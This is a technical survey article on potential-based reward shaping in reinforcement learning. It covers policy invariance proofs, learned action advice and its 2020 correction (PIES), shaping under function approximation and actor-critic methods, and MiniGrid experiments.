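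Other agents could correct the plan. If an agent repeatedly failed to find a flag, it searched the room where the flag should have been. The program then removed the missing flag and computed a new plan. Because the size of each step in potential depended on the plan's length, the correction changed potentials throughout the maze. After a few hundred suboptimal episodes, these agents performed as well as agents that had a correct plan from the start. The values learned under the old potentials did no visible lasting harm, and revising the potential was far better than keeping the flawed one.

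### Identical returns and what an algorithm learns

The telescoping argument works even for potentials with much more complicated inputs than a state and a time. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies it to potentials that depend on all the states the agent has visited. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, allow the potential to depend on anything, including all of the agent's earlier training. For an episode of N steps, they show that from any step t onwards

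shaped return = original return + γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t

where Φ_t is the potential at step t, whatever it depends on. If the expected value of the two added terms does not depend on the action at step t, the optimal policies stay the same.

Like the 2012 theorem, these proofs concern returns, so they do not show that the pooled entries of a Q-table will end up ranking actions correctly. Forbes and colleagues criticise an earlier proof for assuming convergence, noting that many exploration bonuses change over time, so a value function that ignores time "cannot be expected to converge".

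Forbes and colleagues' method shows how strong the transient effects can be. It gives the agent a bonus at every step, for example for reaching states that a predictive model finds surprising, and subtracts the discounted total of these bonuses on the last step. With γ = 1 and a bonus of 0.1 on each of the first 19 steps, the shaping reward on step 20 is −1.9, so an agent that earns a final reward of 1 receives −0.9 on that step. Forbes and colleagues warn that an agent may at first learn that states near the end of an episode are bad and those near the beginning are good. A modified version subtracts the average past bonus from each new one, so that the expected shaping reward is zero on every step, including the last.

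They also see an advantage in the delay. Because the deduction comes only at the end, the agent takes a long time to learn that collecting bonuses gains it nothing, and until then the bonuses guide its exploration. This temporary effect is the whole purpose of shaping here. But their theorem establishes only which policies are optimal, so they overstate it when they say it ensures that the agent will eventually unlearn the false associations.

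What the state has to include depends on what determines the potential. If the potential follows a schedule set in advance, adding time to the state is enough. Bahrpeyma notes that if the potential depends on visit counts, the state has to include them. If it depends on the learner's value estimates, current policy or stored experience, the state has to include those too, and the proof no longer implies that shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original task.

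Restricting how the potential changes can limit the problem. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) considers potentials that depend on the whole training history, such as the number of different states the agent has visited. It proves that if such a potential only rises and stays below some limit, shaping cannot make a policy with a worse original return the best choice at convergence. Such a potential must level off, so its remaining changes eventually become too small to outweigh a real difference in reward.

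In a grid of 400 cells, for example, the count can rise at most 400 times. Each discovery adds 1 to every entry of an unshaped table, and an extra α to the entry for the action that led to the new cell. Once the agent has visited every cell, the additions stop and ordinary Q-learning corrects what remains. But the restriction excludes many useful potentials, such as one based on the distance to the goal, which falls whenever the agent steps back.

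## Learned advice about actions, from the 2015 method to its 2020 correction

A potential that depends only on the state cannot express advice about actions, such as pushing a cart in the direction its pole is leaning. Such advice needs a potential Φ(s,a), which assigns a separate number to each action in a state. In 2015, researchers proposed learning such a potential during training and claimed that this preserved the optimal policy. A 2020 paper showed that it does not. The error came from using the potential's starting value instead of its current value.

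### Potentials that depend on the action

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced action-dependent potentials in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). In the version they called look-ahead advice, an agent takes action a in s, arrives in s′, chooses its next action a′, and receives the shaping reward

F(s,a,s′,a′) = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

These rewards still telescope along a path, but what remains is now the potential of the first state and action together. Under any policy,

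shaped Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a)

The amount subtracted differs between actions, so it can change their ranking. In the state from the previous section, action a ends the episode with a reward of 1.0 and action b ends it with 0.9. If a designer suspects that a is better and sets Φ(s,a) = 0.5 and Φ(s,b) = 0, the shaped values are 0.5 for a and 0.9 for b, and an agent that compares them picks b.

The advice seems to backfire because the agent receives γΦ(s,a), the reward for choosing a next, on the step into s. The Q-value of a counts only later rewards, so it includes the deduction of Φ(s,a) but not that earlier reward. To compare the actions fairly, the agent has to add the potential back and choose the action with the largest Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a), which restores the values 1.0 and 0.9 in the example. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) likewise notes that policy invariance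 requires removing these potentials from the final Q-values.

If Φ is fixed, look-ahead advice is equivalent to Q-value initialization. The substitution used earlier for changing potentials shows this, with U(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a) now the value the agent uses to choose actions. The shaped Sarsa learner's error becomes r + γU(s′,a′) − U(s,a), the same as for an unshaped Sarsa learner whose table U starts at Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s,a). Both learners choose actions using the same values, so they behave alike even if their policy is not advantage-based. Unlike a state potential, Φ(s,a) gives the unshaped learner a preference between actions before its first step.

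### Turning an advice reward into a potential

Experts may find it easier to reward good actions than to design a potential. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, give the example of an expert who sets the potential to 1 for one recommended action and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 1, taking that action usually earns a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1. An agent that adds the potential back still prefers the action at first, and the penalty only corrects its high initial value. But the expert still has no way to specify the shaping reward directly.

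Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, lets the expert write any bounded advice reward R†(s,a) and learns a potential to match it. The agent keeps two tables, Q and Φ. After moving from s to s′ and choosing a′, it does the following:

1. It updates the potential with its own learning rate β, using the advice reward with its sign reversed:

   Φ(s,a) ← Φ(s,a) + β [ −R†(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) ]

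2. It computes the shaping reward from the new potential of the next pair and the old potential of the last one:

   F = γΦ_new(s′,a′) − Φ_old(s,a)

3. It updates Q by Sarsa, using r + F as the reward.

The reversed sign makes the shaping reward approach the advice. Once Φ has converged for a given policy, each entry equals −R†(s,a) plus γ times the expected potential of the next pair. Rearranging gives

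γ E[Φ(s′,a′)] − Φ(s,a) = R†(s,a)

The left-hand side is the expected shaping reward. On a single move, F also includes γ times the difference between the next pair's potential and that potential's expected value, but this term averages to zero.

Suppose the expert mistakenly recommends b in the two-action example, with an advice reward of 0.5 and β = 0.5. The agent receives no shaping reward the first time it tries b because all potentials are still zero, but Φ(s,b) then falls to −0.25. The shaping rewards for the next three tries are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, and they approach 0.5 with further tries.

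Φ and Q change at the same time, and the policy changes with Q. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore require α/β to shrink to zero, so that the policy changes ever more slowly relative to Φ and Φ can keep up with it.

### The claim about a zero start

They argued for policy invariance by summing the shaping rewards from time 0. With the time-stamped form from 2012, the sum leaves only the first potential the agent reads:

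shaped Q*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − Φ₀(s,a)

The agent should therefore add Φ₀ back to Q when it chooses an action. If every potential starts at zero, it can choose from Q alone, as it does with a state potential.

Their first experiment was a small version of the bicycle problem. The agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid from the top left to the bottom right, with a reward only at the goal and at most 10,000 steps per episode. The expert gave an advice reward of 1 for every move right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes, agents that received this reward directly took longer to finish as training went on, because they learned to move in a loop and collect it repeatedly. Agents with the learned potential reached the goal in fewer steps than unshaped agents. They did not test a fixed potential of x + y, which they said performs better at the beginning because the agent does not have to learn it.

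Their second task was a version of Cart Pole with episodes of up to 10,000 steps, and the expert gave 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The table shows the average number of steps per episode over the last tenth of training. The first column of results uses the best discount factor for each method.

| Method | Best γ for each | γ = 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 5,115 | 5,115 |
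| Advice added directly to the reward | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice used as the potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| Fixed potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Potential learned from the advice | 9,982 | 8,662 |

The learned potential did best in both comparisons. It worked best with a discount factor γ of only 0.4, which reduces the penalty for dropping the pole five steps later to about 1 per cent of its size. An agent with that discount factor probably relied mostly on the advice, which was good. Neither experiment tested bad advice.

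### The current potential is the one that matters

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the argument. Anna Harutyunyan, the first author of the 2015 paper, was one of them. The 2015 sum starts at time 0, so its result applies only to the first state and action of training. For a choice at any later time t, the sum has to start at t, and it leaves the potential at that time:

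shaped Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φₜ(s,a)

The agent has to add back Φₜ. Starting the potentials at zero does not help, because the method is meant to move them away from zero. The difference between initial and current potentials is harmless for a state potential, since its current value is the same for every action.

The example with mistaken advice shows the consequence after all the values have converged:

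| Action | Task reward | Final potential | Learned Q-value | With Φ₀ added | With Φₜ added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| b | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

An agent that follows the 2015 rule chooses b permanently. Unlike the misrankings in the previous section, this one does not come from outdated entries, so more experience does not correct it. Using the starting potential in place of the current one has here damaged the final policy as well as early learning.

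### Why full recovery of the advice rules out invariance

The same conclusion follows without the telescoping sum. If the shaping reward equals the advice reward in expectation, the agent learns from an expected reward of R + R† for every action. An agent that receives the advice directly has the same expected rewards, so the two agents have the same correct Q-values and best policies. Arbitrary advice given directly can change the best policy, as it did in the bicycle example, so a method that recovers arbitrary advice in full can change it too.

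The potential equation gives the same result. For a given policy, Φ converges to minus the expected discounted total of future advice, so subtracting Φ from Q adds that total and gives exactly the Q-values for R + R†.

Ng, Harada and Russell had already proved that a bonus cannot be both arbitrary and guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar argument about rewards that depend on the action and do not telescope. The total of these rewards varies with the sequence of actions, so adding them can change which action is best, although good advice may leave the best policy unchanged.

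The 2015 grid suggests how the problem could stay hidden. The advice reward is 1 for any attempt to move right, even into a wall, so with γ = 0.99 an agent that bumps into the right-hand wall forever collects a discounted advice total of 100. The direct route of 38 moves collects only about 32, plus at most 1 for the goal. A fully learned potential would therefore make the wall more attractive than the goal.

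But the potential needs time to reach that point. When an agent bumps into the wall and is about to bump into it again, both terms of F use the same entry of the potential. With β = 0.1, the first update lowers that entry from 0 to −0.1, so the shaping reward is 0.99 × (−0.1) − 0 = −0.099. If the agent keeps bumping into the wall, the shaping reward stays negative for about the first 95 bumps and approaches 1 only after thousands more. The method may have avoided the loop during 100 episodes because it had not yet recovered the advice. Neither paper offers this explanation, but it fits the results.

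### The counterexample

Behboudian and colleagues tested the claim directly on a 2 × 2 grid. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and an episode lasted at most 100 steps. A bad expert gave the agent 1 for moving away from the goal. The agents used Sarsa with γ = 0.3, all values started at zero, and ε fell from 0.1 to 0.

Even with such heavy discounting, the advice is worth more than the goal. From a cell next to the goal, finishing is worth 1, while stepping away and back forever collects 1 on every second move, for a discounted total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.09), or about 1.10.

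In results averaged over 50 runs, agents that used the 2015 rule did not converge to the optimal policy. Starting ε at 0.3 or 0.5 did not fix this, so too little exploration was not the cause. Poor tuning is also an unlikely explanation, because these agents used the best of 16 combinations of α and β (0.2 and 0.5). Agents that added the current potential did converge to the optimal policy.

The same paper confirmed part of the 2015 results. With the original good advice, the method learned faster than unshaped Sarsa on the 20 × 20 grid and on a slightly different pole-balancing task. Experiments with good advice could not reveal the flaw, which was in the method's guarantee.

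### Why the corrected method learned slowly

Adding the current potential restores the guarantee but makes the method much less useful. On the 2 × 2 grid with good advice, agents using the corrected method eventually found the optimal policy but took longer than agents with no advice.

The journal version, *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021), traces this to the timing of the potentials. Good advice is positive, so it makes the potentials of recommended actions negative. While these potentials are still falling, the agent adds a lower potential when choosing an action than the one used in earlier shaping rewards, and this discourages the recommended actions. One action's potential was −0.09 after 10 episodes, −0.56 after 30 and −0.92 after 50. Corrected agents began to find the optimal policy only after about episode 50, when the potentials had nearly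 stopped changing.

The table U makes the effect explicit, in a derivation that is not in either paper. The corrected agent chooses from U = Q + Φₜ. One step changes Q by the shaped update and Φ by β times its own error, so together

U(s,a) ← U(s,a) + α [ r + γU(s′,a′) − U(s,a) ] + β [ −R†(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) ]

(A move that leads straight back to the same state and action adds one more term.) The first bracket is an ordinary Sarsa update without shaping. The advice affects the agent only through the second bracket, which starts at −R† and averages to zero once Φ has converged. The corrected agent is therefore an unshaped learner that at first lowers the value of whatever the expert recommends and later ignores the advice.

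Suppose the expert correctly recommends a with an advice reward of 0.5, and α and β are both 0.5. After trying each action once, an unshaped learner has values of 0.5 for a and 0.45 for b. The advice lowers the corrected agent's value for a to 0.25 and leaves b at 0.45, so the agent prefers the worse action.

With a fixed potential, the second bracket is absent and the advice enters through the starting values, where it has the intended sign. A learned potential that starts at zero lacks this advantage. By the same formula, bad advice should at first steer the corrected agent away from the recommended actions, and this might help the agent.

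### Keeping the advice out of the reward

Behboudian and colleagues' replacement is policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. The agent again keeps two tables, but it learns Q from the task's reward alone. It learns Φ from the negated advice as before, and when it acts greedily it chooses the action with the largest

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a)

Since −Φ estimates the total future advice, the subtraction favours recommended actions. The weight ξ is 1 in the first episode and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, where the designer chooses C.

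At ξ = 1, PIES chooses actions using Q − Φ, the same combination that the 2015 method learns as a single Q-value. PIES keeps Q and Φ in separate tables so that it can withdraw the advice later. Once ξ reaches zero, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner, and the advice has affected its Q-values only by changing which experiences it learned from. Those Q-values now act like starting values, so the agent converges to the optimal policy under the usual conditions, including continued exploration that gradually fades.

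On the 2 × 2 grid, PIES agents found the optimal policy with either expert. Good advice sped up learning only slightly, since unshaped agents solved the task within a few episodes. The improvement was clearer on the 20 × 20 grid, in pole balancing and in Mountain Car, where PIES learned faster than both unshaped Sarsa and the corrected 2015 method. These comparisons leave out the uncorrected method, which had also learned quickly from good advice on the first two of these tasks, so they do not show how much speed, if any, PIES loses in exchange for its guarantee.

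Earlier work supports applying advice to the choice of action. Behboudian and colleagues cite Knox and Stone's experiments with TAMER+RL, which combines human feedback with a task's reward. One of the best methods Knox and Stone compared added the predicted feedback to Q only when choosing an action. TAMER+RL predicted only the immediate feedback, whereas PIES learns a discounted total and can therefore favour an action that leads to recommended actions later.

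The main drawback of PIES is that the designer must choose C, often without knowing in advance how good the advice is. On the small grid, the best setting was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, the two ends of the range tested. With bad advice and C = 50, agents acted partly on the advice until its influence ended, then soon recovered. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises the fixed schedule because it can waste samples and computation on bad advice and may withdraw good advice too early.

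In 2026, Bahrpeyma still presents PIES as the alternative to the 2015 method, with a guarantee that depends on the stated conditions. Behboudian and colleagues used tables and linear function approximation in the original experiments and left tests with neural networks to future work.

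## Why the equivalence fails when values are approximated

When a task has too many states for a table, the learner uses function approximation, which means it computes Q-values from a formula with adjustable weights, such as a neural network. One update then changes the Q-values of many states. For these learners, shaping with a fixed potential is still exactly equivalent to permanently adding the potential to the Q-values. Starting weights can reproduce the effect of this addition only in special cases. In other cases, shaping can affect the final policy as well as the speed of learning.

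### The potential as a frozen offset

Let Q_θ(s,a) be the Q-value that a learner with weights θ computes. After each move it changes its weights by

θ ← θ + αδ ∇Q_θ(s,a)

Here δ is the usual temporal-difference error, and the gradient ∇Q_θ(s,a) is the rate at which Q_θ(s,a) changes with each weight. In a table, each entry is its own weight, so the gradient is 1 for the entry for (s,a) and 0 for all the others, which gives ordinary Q-learning.

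With a fixed potential, the error is

δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q_θ(s′,a′) − Q_θ(s,a)

The substitution used earlier for tables also works here, in a derivation that is not in Wiewiora's note. Define U_θ(s,a) = Q_θ(s,a) + Φ(s). The error becomes

δ = r + γ max U_θ(s′,a′) − U_θ(s,a)

Since Φ does not depend on the weights, U_θ and Q_θ have the same gradient. The shaped learner is therefore identical to an unshaped learner that computes its values as Q_θ plus a fixed offset Φ and trains only θ.

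This holds for any network and with most deep reinforcement learning techniques. The two learners have the same weights and compute the same gradients, so it doesn't matter which optimizer they use, whether they penalize large weights, or whether they learn from fresh experience or from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. Terminal states must still have zero potential.

Two papers on planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, come close to this description. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) uses heuristics, which are quick estimates of the distance to the goal, as potentials, and observes that the shaped agent learns the offset between the optimal values and the potential. *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance* (2025) builds the sum explicitly, adding a network's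 output to a fixed heuristic as a correction. The program truncates the sum when it falls outside the range of possible values, and checks for goal states separately because the network may not give them the right value.

The difficulty of learning the remainder Q* − Φ matters when a network approximates the values. The 2021 paper points out that even a perfect distance estimate needs correcting for discounting. If each step costs 1 and γ = 0.9, a state ten steps from the goal has a value of about −6.5. Using the negated distance, −10, as the potential leaves the network a remainder of 3.5 to learn there, and a different remainder at every other distance. The paper therefore discounts the heuristic before using it as a potential.

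### When starting weights can do the same

To match a shaped learner, an initialized learner needs starting weights that produce Q_θ(s,a) + Φ(s) for every state and action. Each experience must then change both learners' values by the same amount.

Both are possible for some linear learners. These describe each state and action by a list of numbers called features, x(s,a), and compute the Q-value as a weighted sum, w·x(s,a). The gradient is x(s,a) whatever the weights are. Suppose some weights u satisfy u·x(s,a) = Φ(s) for every action in every non-terminal state. An unshaped learner that starts at w + u then has the same first error and gradient as a shaped learner that starts at w, so both make the same change to their weights. Their weights continue to differ by u after every update, and Wiewiora's result holds exactly.

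In the corridor, for example, suppose the only feature is the cell's position, 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, with a separate weight for each action. The potentials 1, 2 and 3 then correspond to adding 1 to both weights. When the agent steps right from A to B, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the error is 0.8 for both learners. The shaped learner's weight for stepping right goes from 0 to 0.08, and the initialized learner's goes from 1 to 1.08. The update also raises the value of stepping right by 0.16 in B and 0.24 in C, although neither learner has tried it there. The two learners' values still differ by 1 in A, 2 in B and 3 in C.

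Now let the potentials of A, B and C be their optimal values, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With one weight per action, an action's values in A, B and C are always in the ratio 1:2:3, so no starting weights can produce these potentials. A designer can still compute shaping rewards from them. The shaped learner then has values of the form Q_w + Φ, which the unshaped learner cannot produce with any weights.

A function approximator may be unable to represent even a constant starting value. Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014), in *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning*, note that optimistic starting values generally require features with a constant norm, meaning that the feature vector has the same length in every state. If features are either 0 or 1 and all weights start at the same positive number, a state's starting value is that number times the count of features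 that equal 1, so states with more such features start higher.

A feature that always equals 1 solves this for constant potentials. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) shows that such a feature also explains reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward. The paper treats the subtraction as shaping with the same potential in every non-terminal state. Centering with a continually updated estimate is then equivalent to adding one trainable number to the whole value function, so convergence guarantees for linear learners carry over. The paper adds that centering does not exactly match a choice of starting values, because the number changes during training.

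### Why neural networks are harder to initialize

Most value networks end in a linear layer. Earlier layers turn the state into a list of features h(s), and the last layer computes

Q(s,a) = v_a·h(s) + b_a

with a set of weights v_a and a bias b_a for each action. A fixed constant potential c has an exact match here, which is to add c to every b_a at the start. The errors then agree for the same reason as in the linear case. The gradients agree because none of them depends on the biases. The argument assumes that the learner does not penalize large biases and that both learners treat terminal states correctly.

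*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) makes the corresponding claim about rewards, that adding a positive constant to all of them amounts to starting the network at lower values. De Asis and colleagues' method differs because its single offset changes for all actions together, whereas a network like DQN trains a separate bias for each action.

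When the potential Φ varies between states, a designer could train the network to reproduce it before learning starts. But this pretraining changes the network's weights, and its gradients depend on those weights, so later experience changes its values differently. Consider a network whose value for input x is v × w × x, and let Φ(x) = x. The shaped learner starts with v = 0 and w = 1, so its value is zero everywhere. The initialized learner starts with v = 1 and w = 1, so its value is x. Suppose both have the same error δ at x = 1, and the learning rate α is such that αδ = 0.1.

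The shaped learner's v rises from 0 to 0.1, and its w stays at 1 because the gradient for w is v × x = 0. Its value plus the potential is 1.1x. In the initialized learner, both weights rise to 1.1 and the value becomes 1.21x, so the same error changes the value by about twice as much. Starting weights of 10 and 0.1 also give an initial value of x, but the same update raises it to about 11x. Any pair of starting weights whose product is 1 gives at least 1.21x after the update, so no initialization of this network matches the shaped learner.

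Training can also overwrite the initial function in states that the agent has not visited. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) illustrated this with a simple regression task in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*. They set the final biases of ten networks to 3 so that outputs started high everywhere, then trained the networks on a few data points. The outputs away from those points did not reliably stay high, and they varied greatly between networks. In a table, by contrast, an action keeps its optimistic value until the agent tries it.

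Shaping does not stop training from changing the values of unvisited states. A constant potential of 3 is equivalent to raising the biases by 3, so training can undo its effect on those states just as easily. When the potential varies across states, Q_θ can still drift in unvisited states, which changes the sum Q_θ + Φ. But because Φ is fixed, its detail, such as a dip around an obstacle, persists in the sum unless Q_θ develops the opposite shape. If a network stores that detail in its weights instead, training can erase it.

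Rashid and colleagues' own remedy also keeps the added term outside the network. Their agent uses

Q_θ(s,a) + C/(N(s,a) + 1)^M

where N(s,a) counts how often the agent has tried the action, and C and M set the size of the bonus and how quickly it fades. The agent uses this sum both to choose actions and to estimate the value of the next state. Unlike a potential Φ(s), the bonus differs between actions and shrinks with experience. In sparse-reward tasks, the method outperformed simpler attempts at optimistic initialization of neural networks.

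### How shaping can change the final policy

In a table, updates eventually remove the influence of the starting values, so a fixed potential affects only early learning. With function approximation, a frozen offset stays in the value estimates, and its effect is permanent if the weights cannot compensate for it.

Suppose a learner in state p can move to x or y with no reward. The episode then ends with a reward of 1 from x or 3 from y. Let γ = 1 and let the potential of p be zero. The learner has a separate entry for each of its two choices in p, but one weight for the values of both x and y, perhaps because its sensors give the same reading in both. The table shows what the learner converges to if it visits x and y equally often.

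| Potentials of x and y | Rewards for ending from x and y | Shared weight | Value in p of moving to x | Value in p of moving to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 and 1 | −2 and 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Without shaping, the two choices in p look equally good to the learner. With potentials of 1 for x and 3 for y, entering y earns 2 more in shaping reward than entering x, and the learner correctly chooses y. With the potentials swapped, it settles on x and earns 1 instead of 3.

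More experience does not correct the mistake. The shared weight adds the same amount to the values of both choices, so those values always differ by the difference in potential. If the agent nearly always goes to x, the weight approaches −2, and the values in p approach 1 for x and −1 for y. The value for x is then right, but the value for y is too low by 4. A learner with separate weights for x and y would learn −2 and 2, and would choose y.

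Policy invariance still holds for returns. Even with the swapped potentials, the shaping rewards cancel, so going to x earns a total of 1 and going to y earns 3. The learner misses the better policy because it cannot represent the values it needs to identify that policy. Without shaping, the two choices have the same target whatever the shared weight is, so no starting value for that weight could reproduce either shaped result.

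Wiewiora suggested that shaping might benefit an agent with a restricted representation of state. The example supports this suggestion, but it also shows that shaping can permanently harm such an agent. Whether shaping helps or harms depends on how the potential relates to what the representation leaves out.

*SUAF* (2026) gives a general condition for a method that estimates advantages from a limited set of features. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. The method handles the immediate reward exactly and approximates only future rewards, so shaping can help by moving value from the future into the immediate reward. If b is the part of the original estimate that the features miss, and z is what the potential adds to it, shaping does not increase the squared error if and only if

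2⟨b,z⟩ + ‖z‖² ≤ 0

This means that the length of b + z is at most the length of b. If the only missing component is 2, for example, adding −2 removes the error, adding −4 reverses its sign without changing its size, and adding 1 increases it. Using the policy's true value function as the potential gives zero error, but if the designer already knew that function, there would be little left to learn.

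Shaping can improve a decision without reducing the error in the values. In the example with x and y, let d be the potential of y minus that of x. The squared error in each merged state is ((2 − d)/2)², which is 1 without shaping and 4 for both d = −2 and d = 6. The agent in p chooses wrongly when d = −2 but correctly when d = 6, because any positive d makes it prefer y. *SUAF* therefore judges a potential by its effect on the estimated advantages and not by the accuracy of state values alone.

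### The identity for actor-critic methods

Many current algorithms, including PPO, train two networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the value V(s) of each state under the actor's policy. The learner computes the temporal-difference error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and makes an action more likely if it led to positive errors. PPO usually applies generalized advantage estimation, which adds up the errors of later steps with a weight of γλ per step, where λ lies between 0 and 1. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), which introduced the method, notes that potential-based shaping leaves the true advantages unchanged for any policy.

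Khabibullaev and Dandekar state the corresponding identity for the errors. If the shaped learner's critic is V − Φ, then

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

When the shaped critic equals V − Φ, every potential cancels and the actor receives the same training signal as it would without shaping. Shaping can therefore influence the actor only while the shaped critic differs from V − Φ. Both critics usually start with outputs near zero, so the shaped critic does not yet account for the potential. In the corridor, with potentials of 1 in A and 2 in B, the first step from A to B has an error of 0.8 with shaping and 0 without. Once the shaped critic outputs −1 in A and −2 in B, the error with shaping is 0.8 − 1.8 + 1 = 0, and the bonus no longer encourages the step.

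Several common practices and limitations spoil the identity:

- Reward normalization divides rewards by a running estimate of their scale. A constant divisor would be harmless, but shaping changes the scale, so the shaped and unshaped learners divide the task's reward by different amounts. The divisor also changes during training. If it is 0.5 when the agent enters a state and 1 when it leaves, the agent receives 2γΦ(s) on entry and loses only Φ(s) on departure.
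- Reward clipping cuts off large shaping rewards, which the critic then cannot cancel.
- Time limits cause errors if the shaping reward and the critic treat the cut-off differently. Suppose the potential of the last state is −1 and γ = 0.99. If the program sets that potential to zero but still adds the critic's estimate of later reward, the agent receives 0.99 too much for running out of time.
- The critic may be unable to represent V − Φ. This happens when the potential depends on information that the critic does not receive.

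Bahrpeyma also says that reward normalization and critics that learn from their own estimates complicate guarantees about shaping in deep reinforcement learning.

### Shaping for an agent with a limited view

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments include both reward normalization and a critic with incomplete information. They use two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In LavaCrossing, described earlier, a line of lava with a single gap crosses a 9 × 9 grid. SimpleCrossing has a wall instead of lava. The layout changed every episode in both tasks. The agent received a reward between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, depending on how quickly it got there, and nothing otherwise.

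The actor and critic had no memory and received as input only a square of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around the agent. The program computed the straight-line and path-based potentials from the full map and scaled both to −1 at the start. The shaping terms telescope along every path the agent can take, so shaping preserves the ranking of policies even for agents with a limited view, apart from a small error at the time limit.

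Khabibullaev and Dandekar registered their conditions, measures and statistical tests in advance, then did 160 runs of 3 million steps each, ten for each combination of reward, task and view. Their main measure was the average height of the learning curve, which is 0 for an agent that never succeeds in evaluation and 1 for one that always does. The table shows the differences in this measure for the registered comparisons among the two potentials and no shaping, with p-values corrected for multiple tests.

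| Comparison | Lava, 7 × 7 | Lava, 5 × 5 | Wall, 7 × 7 | Wall, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path minus straight-line | +0.39 (p = 0.014) | +0.34 (p = 0.010) | −0.02 (p = 1.0) | −0.17 (p = 0.42) |
| Path minus no shaping | +0.27 (p = 0.0499) | +0.35 (p = 0.007) | −0.01 (p = 1.0) | −0.29 (p = 0.22) |
| Straight-line minus no shaping | −0.12 (p = 1.0) | +0.02 (p = 0.91) | +0.02 (p = 1.0) | −0.12 (p = 0.002) |

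The path-based potential helped on the lava task with both views. Unshaped agents mostly failed because they did not find the gap. In five analysed runs, 88 per cent of the episodes that ran out of time ended before the agent had crossed the lava. The shortest path leads through the gap, so this potential guided agents to it. On the wall task with the larger view, unshaped agents already scored 0.89, which left little room for improvement.

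With the smaller view on the wall task, the straight-line potential slowed learning. The difference was modest but had the smallest p-value in the table. In their summary, Khabibullaev and Dandekar mention only that this potential did not differ from the baseline on the lava task.

They also preregistered a test of whether shaping helps more when the view is smaller. They measured how many steps agents took to reach the goal after crossing the barrier, and found no detectable effect. The intervals were wide (one ran from 17.7 fewer steps to 6.6 more), so the test could have missed a real effect. A smaller view makes the information in the potential more useful but also makes V − Φ harder for the critic to learn, and these two influences might have offset each other.

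### Early deaths and runs that never learned

Most of the remaining findings are exploratory, meaning that Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not register tests for them. One concerns the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps:

| View | No shaping | Path-based potential | Straight-line potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 0.225 | 0.289 | 0.533 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.187 | 0.430 | 0.582 |

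Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted that the large immediate reward for stepping into lava would cause more deaths. That reward cannot fully explain the gap between the two potentials, because it is about 0.5 under both of them halfway to the goal. The straight-line potential also rewards walking straight toward the barrier, which probably brings agents next to the lava more often.

Another condition lowered the straight-line potential by about 0.12 in cells next to lava, to keep agents away. This did not detectably change the learning curve in a registered comparison with the plain straight-line potential (+0.02, p = 1.0). The death rate was 0.563. The rule for terminal states may explain this result. Lowering a cell's potential makes the cell less rewarding to enter, but it also adds the same 0.12 to the reward for stepping from that cell into the lava.

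On the wall task with the 5 × 5 view, three of the ten runs with the path-based potential never learned, and their agents moved in loops until time ran out. The other seven reached success rates of 0.94 to 1, and all ten unshaped runs learned. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out had a higher undiscounted total reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

The explanation may be that negative potentials reward waiting, just as they rewarded bumping into the wall in the corridor. With γ = 0.99, standing at the start for all 324 steps earns an undiscounted total of 3.24. With discounting, the same wait earns about 0.96, just under the total shaping reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so waiting is never the better policy. But PPO normalizes rewards and learns from short stretches of experience, so the undiscounted amounts might still have affected what it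 learned.

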